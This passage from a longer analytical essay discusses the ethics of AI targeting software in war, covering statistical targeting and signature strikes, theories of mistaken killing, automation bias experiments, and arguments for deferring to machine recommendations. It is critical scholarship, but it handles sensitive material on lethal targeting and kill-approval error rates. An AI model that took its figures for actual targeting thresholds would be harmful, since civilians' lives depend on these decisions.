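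More time helps little if the reviewer looks only at the evidence the software has already used. If the program flagged a man because of his calls, finding those calls in the log may make her feel surer, but the chance that he is a fighter is still about 74%. An independent source can raise that chance. Suppose it confirms 90% of the flagged fighters and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. The full list then shrinks to 24,300 fighters and 970 other people, so about 96% of those left are fighters. That calculation fails if both sources make the same mistakes, for instance because an informant got the name from someone who had seen the list.

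Even then, the list includes 970 innocent people. Someone who thinks 96% is good enough for one strike has to consider whether it is good enough for 25,270 strikes.

### The dispute over signature strikes

Armed forces were killing people based on patterns long before Lavender. In "signature strikes", American drones attacked unidentified people because they showed features that analysts associated with terrorism, whereas "personality strikes" targeted known individuals. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cited a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were mid-level or senior enough for anyone to have known their identities beforehand. Software already helped to find the patterns. Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012) described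 algorithms that picked out individual movements and networks from long periods of surveillance.

Heller proposed in a lecture, as reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), that a strike is lawful only if it passes two tests. Fitting the signature must be legally enough to make someone a target, and there must be enough evidence that this person fits it.

By these tests, Heller accepted attacks on people transporting weapons and on known al-Qaeda compounds. He rejected three other signatures: being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and travelling by truck in an armed group through territory al-Qaeda controlled. Carrying a gun wasn't enough either, since nearly all men in Yemen did. "Facilitating" terrorism counted if it meant guiding an armed group, but not if it meant cooking for fighters or giving them a bed.

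A single score merges Heller's two questions, which are whether a fact about someone would make him a lawful target and whether the evidence establishes that fact. The army may be able to prove that a man belongs to a chat group, but that membership may carry no legal weight. Membership in the armed wing would be enough to make him a lawful target, but the evidence for it may be thin. Both cases could produce a score of 85, so an officer needs to see which facts the score is based on.

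Heller also noted that no international standard specifies how certain an attacker must be. The US government kept its signatures and evidence secret, so outsiders could not judge how certain it had been. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. That reverses the rule of doubt. It also makes the recorded error rate unreliable, because mistaken killings are counted as successes, and software trained on such records would learn to repeat the mistakes.

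### Is group likelihood ever enough?

Someone who defends acting on statistics can argue like this:

1. All evidence leaves some chance that the target is innocent.
2. For the target, only the size of that chance matters, and not where it comes from.
3. So if an officer may act on evidence about the individual, he may also act on group evidence that makes guilt equally likely.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Two cases test the second. In the first case, 74 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters, and an officer sees one of the men cross the yard. The man has a 74% chance of being a fighter. In the second case, a camera filmed someone loading rockets, and a face match makes it 74% likely that the man in the yard is that person. Most people will find the second case stronger, though the probability is the same. The match depends on this man's own face and on something the filmed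 man did, and most innocent men would not have matched. In the first case, every innocent man in the compound falls under the same suspicion, whatever he does.

That is a good reason to reject the second premise, though 74% is poor grounds for killing in either case. Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, gives another reason. In one of her cases, a woman at a cash machine knows that robbers in the area are statistically most likely to be black men. When a black man hurries in from the rain and reaches into his pocket for his wallet, she tasers him. Bolinger grants that the woman's evidence may well support her belief that he is a robber, but argues that a rule allowing people to act on such evidence would concentrate the risk of mistaken harm on one group.

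But individual evidence isn't always enough for her either. In another case, an extremely reliable source tells a dignitary that a particular man is an assassin. The dignitary disables him when he comes to shake hands, but the source was wrong. Most people judge that the dignitary is blameless but has still wronged the man, because he did nothing to bring it on himself. They don't think a woman wrongs a man by tasering him if he followed her down a dark street and rushed at her to frighten her.

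Bolinger explains the difference through signals. On this account, a defender who harms an innocent person does not wrong him if he gave a recognised sign of aggression and the defender made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and had no contrary evidence. Everyone in the community must know that giving the sign makes a person vulnerable to defensive harm, and people must usually be able to avoid giving it without undue hardship.

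Software that scores people on secret features fails the first of these two conditions, since nobody in the city knows which behaviour will get them bombed. It often fails the second too, because people cannot always avoid the features it scores. Refugees change phones because they lose them, for example, and people cannot easily cut their ties to a cousin. A sign such as aiming a rocket launcher at a convoy could meet both conditions.

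This standard would not make clandestine fighters almost untouchable, even though they take care to give no such signs. Bolinger's conditions apply to mistakes, and killing a fighter who may lawfully be attacked need not depend on a signal. The conditions imply that when a secret score leads to an innocent man's death, he has been wronged even if the officer was careful, and the usual view is that apology and compensation are due. American practice falls short of that. In *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, Zahn (2026) reported that the US military had still not accounted for dozens of the people it harmed in 2025.

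Bolinger wrote about people who share a society and may have only seconds to save themselves. An officer reviewing a planned strike usually faces no danger and can often wait, so her duty to look for better evidence is, if anything, stronger than theirs.

### The risk an officer accepts

Bolinger asks whether the victim is wronged at all, while Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, asks how serious the wrong is. He argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the person was innocent. In his example, a sniper is shooting into a crowd. In one version, Allie hears on the radio that the shots are coming from a particular building, and through a telescope she sees a man there apparently aiming a rifle. She puts the chance that he is innocent at 1% and blows up the building, but he was holding a camera with a long lens. In the other version, she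 has no telescope and no report of where the shots are coming from, and she puts the chance at 80%. Lazar holds that she wrongs the same innocent man more seriously when she kills him in this second version.

He gives two reasons. Taking the larger risk shows greater disrespect for the man's life, and it makes his survival depend more on luck. A critic could reply that the two killings are equally wrong and that Allie merely deserves more blame for the second. Lazar answers with a case in which Allie takes the larger risk because someone has secretly drugged her. She is probably blameless, but her act still shows the same disregard for the victim.

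Lazar also infers from the odds how much the killer values the victim's life. If Allie demolishes a building for profit with an 80% chance that an innocent person is inside, she values avoiding that death at no more than 1.25 times the profit. The same reasoning applies to a flagged man, except that killing him brings a military benefit only if he is a fighter. An officer who goes ahead with a 74% chance that he is a fighter accepts 0.26 innocent deaths for every 0.74 fighters killed, and so values an innocent life at no more than about 2.8 times the benefit of killing one fighter. At 96%, after the independent check, the limit is about 25 times. An officer who could have made that check but didn't shows even less regard for the man.

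Under this approach, the required level of certainty varies with the stakes. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) compares it with a fixed threshold, like "beyond a reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial, and concludes that the fixed threshold faces insurmountable obstacles. One problem is that a fixed threshold requires the same certainty for striking a gunman who is firing into a crowd as for striking a courier asleep at home, although waiting leads to deaths in the first case and perhaps does no harm in the second. In practice, though, a commander who wants a strike can exaggerate its value to lower the certainty a flexible standard requires. Setting a minimum level of evidence, and requiring more when there is time, would limit that abuse.

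### Reasonable mistakes and culpable ignorance

Targeting software might flag a pharmacist because militants, who are his customers, keep phoning him. If an officer approves an attack that kills him, how much she is to blame depends on what she did beforehand.

If she checked the phone records, asked for a separate source and got a convincing report that confused the pharmacist with his brother, she made a reasonable mistake. She took as much care as anyone could fairly expect and had no sign of the error.

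Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Suppose the file lists the man's shop, and the officer skims past it. She doesn't realise there is an innocent explanation for the calls, but she should have.

An officer is reckless if she realises that the man may not be a target and approves the strike anyway. For example, she might see the address of the shop, think that he may only be selling medicine, and approve the strike because the list is due at noon. An officer is also reckless if she has no doubts about this particular man but knows that one flag in four is wrong and approves his name without checking.

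Culpable ignorance is ignorance that is the person's own fault. It can lead to a negligent mistake, but it can also be deliberate. An officer who suspects that the list is full of errors might skip the briefing on error rates so that she can later say truthfully that she didn't know. Her ignorance shouldn't excuse her, because she arranged it. Philosophers disagree about whether she is to blame only for skipping the briefing or also for the death of someone wrongly listed, since a colleague who skipped it too might by luck never receive a wrong name.

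Deliberate ignorance is also a problem for Lazar's view, on which how wrong a killing is depends on the killer's own sincere and sane estimate of the risk. If the officer avoids the briefing and comes to believe that only 1% of flags are mistaken, the killing seems to become less wrong because she avoided it. Lazar can reply that we should judge the officer separately from the act and blame her for how she formed her belief. That is plausible, but it means an army cannot judge its officers only by what they believed when they approved a strike.

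Often the reviewers' ignorance begins with their commander. If the commander never orders a test of the list, the reviewers have no error rate to learn. They can still ask for a test, and a refusal would be a warning sign.

### Human intelligence is fallible too

Defenders of targeting software can fairly point out that people also misidentify targets. Informants lie to settle scores, analysts misread video, and the signature strikes relied heavily on human judgement. Defenders can ask why, if a program is right 74% of the time and an informant 60%, we should demand more of the program.

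An officer shouldn't kill someone on the word of an informant who is right 60% of the time, because the rule of doubt applies to informants as well as software. But comparing their accuracy leaves out how many names each produces. If the informant names 500 men, about 200 are innocent, while the software in the example flags 9,700 innocent people. An army that acts on every name can therefore kill far more innocent people after switching to a more accurate source.

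It is also hard to say which source is more accurate in general. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that reliability always depends on the task, the user and the setting. A rifle that works well in a forest may jam in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will keep it working longer than a novice. Missiles that home in on the strongest radio signal will predictably hit a civilian transmitter if fired in the wrong place. So the useful comparison is between officers with the software and officers without it, on the same kind of target and under the same time pressure. Two further questions are whether people trust scores too much and whether they should obey a machine that does better than they do.

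Software and informants also fail differently. An officer can ask an informant how he knows something and catch a lie or mistake. An informant who is wrong about one family may still be right about the next, whereas a faulty feature in a model can put thousands of people on the list for the same bad reason. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may never notice the pattern. Software is sometimes the better source, for example when it compares dates across thousands of records that no analyst has time to read. An officer then has good reason to use it, including to look for evidence that a flagged person is a civilian.

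## Automation bias and algorithm aversion

An officer who knows how often a program errs may still give its output too much or too little weight. Automation bias is giving the output more weight than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. Writers on military AI have worried mostly about automation bias, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Students in California usually gave up their own answers when a robot disagreed with them, while Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike on a human officer's advice than on a program's.

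Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a man the software wrongly flagged. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Some Maven users reportedly expected the platform to flag outdated records, and anyone who did not check the date on the Minab file for that reason made an error of omission.

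### Reliance and reliability

A single mistake made by following a program doesn't prove automation bias. Suppose an officer classifies 80% of vehicles correctly and a program 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 vehicles, they will disagree on about 23, and the program will be right on about 19 of those. If the officer always sides with the program, she cuts her errors from 20 to 5. In four of those five cases she gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, and she would look biased to an investigator who saw only those four. Following the program was still her best policy, unless she could have told from the screen which of its answers were wrong.

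Suppose an operator identifies 80 of every 100 vehicles correctly on her own, and a program identifies 95 correctly. If she always defers to the program, adopting its answer in place of her own judgement, she makes 5 errors instead of 20. Ignoring it would be algorithm aversion and would lead to 15 extra errors. If the program were right only 60% of the time, always deferring to it would double her errors from 20 to 40, and it would be automation bias. Her behaviour is the same with either program, so whether she trusts it too much depends on its record and on the warning signs she could have seen.

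Diagnosing either fault therefore requires knowing how accurate the program is on this kind of target and how accurate the officer is without it. The public rarely gets both figures. In the 2024 figures, Maven was much less accurate than human analysts, so an analyst who always sided with that version would have made more mistakes. Nobody has published the same comparison for the version used in Iran.

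### Obeying a rule against checking

Someone who watches an officer approve a name in 20 seconds can't tell whether he trusts the program too much or is following orders. According to the intelligence officers who described Lavender to Abraham, the army had told reviewers that they didn't need to examine why the program marked someone. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares this kind of software to a specialised search engine and argues that the legal and ethical issue is what happens after the software's initial screening. If a command has removed the vetting that should follow, a reviewer who doubts the program but obeys orders will approve the same names as one who trusts it.

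Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) make the same distinction in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They write that when personnel following standard procedures trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision high in the organisation, not the operator's bias. They also think that the early reports of seconds-long reviews in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders would accept.

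One could tell the two explanations apart by giving the reviewer time, access to the sources and permission to use them. If he starts opening the phone records, the rule was the problem. If he keeps approving names at the same speed, he probably trusts the program too much, or has stopped caring. The two can also reinforce each other, since a reviewer who never checks never discovers a mistake, and may after some months sincerely believe that there are few to find.

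### Patriot and Vincennes

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified and shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and planes. They also point to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, so the crews may have been following organisational habit as much as their own bias.

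In July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing, whereas crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

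It is unclear how much the crew distrusted the system and how much they misread it. Only distrust is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, and training sailors to trust their computer would not stop a frightened one from misreading it. Still, a general habit of distrust could not have saved the 290 people on the airliner, though it might have saved the three whom the Patriots killed. The case is therefore a serious objection to the view that officers make civilians safer simply by being ready to overrule the machine.

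### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 135 students played the operator of an armed drone over 12 rounds. In each round, a student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried.

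After answering and rating their confidence, the students heard the opinion of a robot, which was either in the room or projected onto a screen. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the devastation left by a drone strike. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It disagreed with them in half of the rounds, regardless of whether their answer was right.

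When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and 61.9% of the time their decision about whether to kill contradicted their first identification. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their first identifications were right in 72.1% of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no difference.

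The robot disagreed without regard to the truth, and the students were usually right, so most of its disagreements must have been wrong. The students would have done best to ignore it, but they didn't know that. Nobody told them after a round whether they had been right, and they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. A person who is guessing and thinks her adviser is better at the task has good reason to follow the advice.

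The error was therefore probably in what participants believed about the robot. In a second online experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, 423 adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, though they had no evidence for that difference. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected by chance. Participants still reversed their identifications in 65.1% of cases when the robot's opinions appeared only as text in a box, so its humanlike manner explains very little of the effect.

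People also change their answers when a confident colleague disagrees. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so the results can't show how much of the effect was due to the adviser being a machine. The task was a memory test, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

Participants were less likely to change their answer when they had first answered "civilians". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than they resist bad advice to hold back. Such resistance would be welcome in targeting, but it may not occur there, because the participants had committed to an answer before they received the advice. An officer who receives a list of suspected militants usually sees the machine's answer before forming his own.

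### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

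People who knew least about AI changed their answers after 20% of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by saying that beginners overestimate what they understand. In their account, people who know least about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are impressed by it, and people who know more have learned where it fails.

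A switch isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The curve shows how much people relied on the algorithm, but their accuracy is also needed to tell whether they relied on it too much. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately, which supports the explanation. People with perfect practice scores also rightly switched less than people who had got everything wrong (18% against more than 25%).

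Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with advice from an algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
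| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in brackets are shares of all the rounds in the top row, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. The estimates in the bottom row come from 870 rounds, across both groups, in which the algorithm was wrong, and are adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. These rates are roughly twice as high because about half of the advice was wrong. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

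Kahn and colleagues interpret the 44% and 45% as algorithm aversion, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the data seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the advice came from an algorithm in four of the nine experimental conditions, so there should be about 524 rounds before that selection, and the table has 516. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the algorithm agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

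The same problem makes it misleading to compare 8.3% with the 58.3% from the robot experiment, which covers only disagreements. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If they did about as well in the timed rounds, the cadets deferred in roughly 11% of the cases in which wrong advice contradicted them, and the public in roughly 35%. These rough estimates suggest that young civilians who had a picture to look at deferred less than Holbrook's students, and cadets much less.

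Kahn and colleagues attribute the cadets' better performance to West Point's training in decision-making and AI, but admit that they can't prove it. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to them. The public sample hardly reacted to the description. Justified trust requires paying attention to an adviser's record, so the cadets' response to the description is better evidence of good judgement than their low error rate alone.

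But the cadets differed from the public in other ways. More of them studied science or engineering, they answered three years later, and their sample included only the 45% of invited cadets who completed the survey. The public's practice score was close to chance, so many members of the public had little reason to prefer their own answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task probably does not explain all of it. Testing the effect of the training would require cadets who had not yet received it.

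### Labels on a video

In the Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 military cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera, and used a mouse to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips had on-screen labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

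The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets made the right decision, but the object the stranger held had a large effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, gives estimates for a man in military clothing with a wrong label on the screen. In the clearer footage, the chance of a right decision was 94% if he carried a rifle but 32% if he carried an oddly shaped camera, which means the cadets would usually have shot the man with the camera. The analysis gave no sign that correct labels made right decisions more likely.

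After the first round, with 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for the other 27. More of these cadets reported that the labels had influenced them, but the labels still had no significant effect on their decisions. With so few cadets, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. In one of the blurred series, cadets had an estimated 87% chance of deciding correctly with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that difference was not significant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that labels have no effect when footage is unclear, though it is somewhat better evidence that they have little effect on decisions about clear footage.

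### When a strike would kill civilians

In all these experiments, participants only had to find the correct answer. An officer who approves a strike must also decide whether the expected civilian deaths are acceptable. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied that decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. They built a close copy of a real decision-support system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

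Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily on advice from a human intelligence officer than from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It narrowed when participants received more detailed information, and Shereshevsky writes that it disappeared. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical scholars for repeating the claim that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations without testing it, though he adds that this is one study with clear limitations.

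This is the most relevant of the experiments, because it used military personnel, a realistic interface and decisions about civilian lives, and it is the most direct challenge to the usual account of Gaza. But comparing the software with a human officer doesn't show whether people trust the software too little. If the software is less reliable, preferring the human is good judgement, not aversion. People can also be warier of a machine than of a colleague and still trust both too much. Suppose that only 40% of a set of proposed strikes are lawful, and that officers approve 80% when a colleague proposes them and 70% when a program does. By this measure the officers are averse to the program, but they still approve far too many of its strikes.

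The effect of explanation is open to two readings as well. More detail may help an officer to see which recommendations are sound, in which case approvals should rise for good targets and fall for bad ones. It may also simply make every recommendation more persuasive. The researchers report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, which favours the first reading, but a higher approval rate by itself would fit either. (How to design explanations that help officers to object is a question about contesting these systems.)

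Distrust of an AI system also does little to limit killing if the system recommends enough targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Officers who rejected nine out of ten would still approve 1,825, about 18 times the analysts' total. He argues that armies used to spare many lawful targets partly because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all, and that this restraint weakens even if every officer judges each recommendation carefully.

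### Why the results differ

What people could see probably explains most of the difference. Holbrook's students had to rely on their memory of a briefly shown symbol, and the less confident they were, the more readily they deferred. The people who identified aircraft could compare a picture with a guide. The Australian cadets watched the man and his weapon. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes over a system whose workings they don't understand, partly because they have relied on their eyes all their lives.

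Warnings about errors seem to matter less than seeing the errors. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had told their Australian cadets that labels could be wrong, and they think this may have led some to ignore the labels. But Holbrook's robot had also warned students that it was fallible, and they followed it anyway, never learning whether it had been right. The cadets could see the software's mistakes, because a label reading "rifle" over a camera is visibly wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first one.

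That loss of trust can be excessive. One visible mistake is little evidence against a system that is right 95% of the time, and a cadet who ignores the system from then on will make more errors than one who keeps using it. But if the makers described their system as nearly perfect, a single mistake is a good reason to doubt it. So seeing a first error could make an officer either too distrustful or better calibrated, depending on how accurate she had reason to expect the system to be.

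High stakes alone don't make people distrust a machine, since the robot influenced Holbrook's students even though they saw pictures of children. The two studies' results may differ because only the Israeli one gave participants a cautious option. Holbrook's instructions said that letting enemies escape would also lead to civilian deaths, so caution gave no reason to prefer one answer to the other. An Israeli participant who worried about the people near the target could refuse the strike. Asking officers to approve or refuse a strike may therefore produce more caution than asking them to sort people into enemies and civilians, even when the consequences are the same.

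Training could explain part of the pattern, since students and online volunteers deferred most and military participants were more independent. But nobody gave the memory test to soldiers. Experience might protect them, or they might reverse their answers just as often once they could no longer see what they were judging.

If visibility matters as much as it seems to, the risk of automation bias varies along the path from data to strike. A pilot with live video is in roughly the same position as the Australian cadets and can check a label against the video. A reviewer who gets a name, a score and a summary is more like the students with the robot, because nothing he sees would look different if the program were wrong. The commander sees even less of the raw material and may be at even greater risk.

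### What a targeting cell adds

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, whereas officers in a targeting cell may review dozens of names a day for months. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say that fatigue and urgency, among other things, still need study. Some of their cadets found 20 seconds too long to make them feel any pressure, and one officer in Gaza said he spent about that long on each target.

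Over months of use, officers may start to ignore software if they keep finding errors in it, or stop checking for errors if it works well. Earlier research gives some reason to expect the latter. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for targeting, improving the software would reduce the number of wrong recommendations but also make officers less likely to catch those that remain.

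No participant had a quota either. Abraham's sources described pressure from superiors for more targets, and under such pressure an officer may approve a name he doubts. This would look like automation bias even though he doesn't trust the program. An experiment could distinguish automation bias from yielding to pressure by asking officers privately how likely each target was to be genuine and comparing their answers with their approvals.

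Rank could have a similar effect. The participants decided alone, and no superior had endorsed the machine's answer. In a real unit, a lieutenant who rejects a recommendation may be contradicting a colonel who approved the system. She may also assume that someone has already checked the file. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. Most of what we know about military users of these systems comes from cadets in their early twenties, who don't yet hold the relevant posts.

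The largest gap in the research concerns errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not measure these errors, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Holbrook's robot gave an opinion in every round, so that experiment did not test them either. The Australian study compared labelled clips with unlabelled ones, but did not test whether a gunner who had come to rely on labels would miss a weapon that the software failed to mark. What officials called overreliance at Minab was an error of this kind, because people expected a warning and none came. To study such errors, researchers would have to give reviewers files that the software has passed without comment, including one with a years-old record, and count how many people check the date.

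## When it is wrong to defer to the machine

An operator who defers to a program more accurate than herself will make fewer mistakes. In the vehicle example, she made 5 errors in 100 by always deferring and 20 by trusting herself. But error counts alone don't establish that she ought to defer, or that an officer who insists on her own judgement is recklessly endangering civilians, because those are moral conclusions.

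### The argument for deference

1. An operator should act so as to cause the fewest wrongful killings.
2. The system errs less often than the operator.
3. So the operator should follow the system.

When she and the machine disagree, as with the vehicles, she is usually the one who is mistaken. If she overrules it whenever it seems wrong to her, she gets no benefit from it. Defenders of deference can also point to the *Vincennes*, whose crew misread or misreported correct data from the ship's computer and shot down an airliner.

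The second premise needs correcting because it does not distinguish between wrongly approving a strike on a civilian and wrongly rejecting a strike on a fighter. Suppose an officer reviews 100 files, half of them on fighters and half on civilians. She wrongly approves strikes on 2 civilians and wrongly rejects strikes on 18 fighters. The program wrongly approves strikes on 4 civilians and wrongly rejects a strike on 1 fighter. If she followed the program, she would cut her errors from 20 to 5 but double the number of civilians killed. The premise supports the conclusion only if "errs less" means "recommends fewer wrongful killings".

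Even then, the first premise supports attacking only when the program recommends a target and the officer independently agrees, rather than deferring to the program. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will approve only about 4% of the program's wrongful recommendations, and wrongful killings fall from four to about 0.2. But she will also turn down about 18 of the 49 fighters it correctly identified. A defender of deference has to say that those 18 matter because they will go on to kill people. That is often true in war, but it changes the argument from minimising wrongful killings, which an operator could do by never attacking anyone, to weighing deaths from attacking against deaths from holding back.

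### Raz on authority

The argument resembles Raz's theory of when people should obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. For example, a patient who wants to get well does better to take the dose her doctor prescribes than to work out her own. On this account, the directive replaces some of the person's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them.

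Cyr (2019), in *AI & Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's theory of authority to algorithmic decision support. The theory is attractive because following a directive saves the time and effort of full deliberation. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, classes Raz's view among "indirect" theories, which recommend a procedure because it gives the best results in the long run, even though it is not the best in every case. An officer who defers on these grounds knows that some of the strikes she approves will be mistakes, but she accepts them because her own judgement would produce more.

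Raz's theory also requires that, in the matter at hand, getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. The argument for deference leaves this condition out. Drug doses plainly meet it, but critics of deference dispute whether killing does.

Cyr also identifies a lack of transparency as a problem for the idea that a directive can replace a person's own reasons. Suppose an officer notices that a flagged man runs a pharmacy. If the program already took his job into account, she would count it twice by lowering his score because of it. If the program didn't have that fact, she would ignore it by deferring. Without knowing what went into the score, she can't tell whether adjusting it or deferring to it would be the mistake.

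*Against Deference to Authority* criticises Raz on his own terms. It argues that people will probably get better results from an automatic habit of obeying, which they can break when there is good reason, than from treating the directive as excluding their other reasons. The paper is about obeying the state, but the point applies well to targeting. An officer with this habit would follow the program quickly in ordinary cases and stop when something looked badly wrong. She would keep most of the speed of deferring, provided she could recognise the exceptions.

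### Unknown records and unusual cases

Often an officer can't tell whether the second premise is true, because nobody has measured the program's accuracy on the targets in front of her. Test results from elsewhere may mislead. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson 2026) gives the example of a model trained on a rural environment that an army then uses in a city without retraining it. When the program's accuracy is unknown, the officer has no basis for letting its score override other evidence, and the rule of doubt then favours the person on the list. This doesn't show that she should trust her own judgment instead, since her accuracy is usually unknown too.

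A program with a good overall record can still do badly on unusual cases. Suppose it is right on 97% of 950 ordinary files and 57% of 50 unusual ones, such as those of refugees who have just swapped phones. Overall it is right 95% of the time. An officer who is right on 80% of both kinds should defer on the ordinary files and use her own judgement on the unusual ones. She would then get about 11 or 12 more files right than if she always deferred.

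This depends on her knowing which files are unusual. If she also treats 300 ordinary files as exceptions, she loses 51 correct answers and ends up well behind the officer who always defers. People easily see special circumstances in a case they have spent time on. So an officer needs more than a feeling that the case is different; she needs a definite reason to think the program is unreliable for that case, such as a kind of person missing from its training data.

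### Questions without an answer key

A program's error rate cannot be measured for some of the questions in a strike file. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of this software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. A program may well be better than an officer at finding a phone, and investigators can later check whether it was right. But whether cooking for fighters makes someone a lawful target is a question of legal qualification, which depends on what the law means and cannot be answered from past phone records.

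Proportionality is harder still. Software can estimate how many people are in a building and how many a given bomb would kill, and an officer might reasonably defer to it on both figures. She then has to decide whether, for example, eleven deaths would be excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying a radio transmitter. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, accepts that such tools can improve commanders' awareness of a situation but raises concerns about the role left for human thought.

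Engineers could train a program on thousands of past decisions and test how well it predicts what commanders approve. But its score would measure agreement with those commanders, who may have been wrong. If they had routinely accepted 15 civilian deaths for one junior militant, a program that did the same would look highly accurate. Premise 2 has no clear meaning here, because there is no agreed list of right answers for counting the officer's errors or the program's. A program might still help her notice that she is treating two similar strikes differently.

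### Why automation bias is a moral fault

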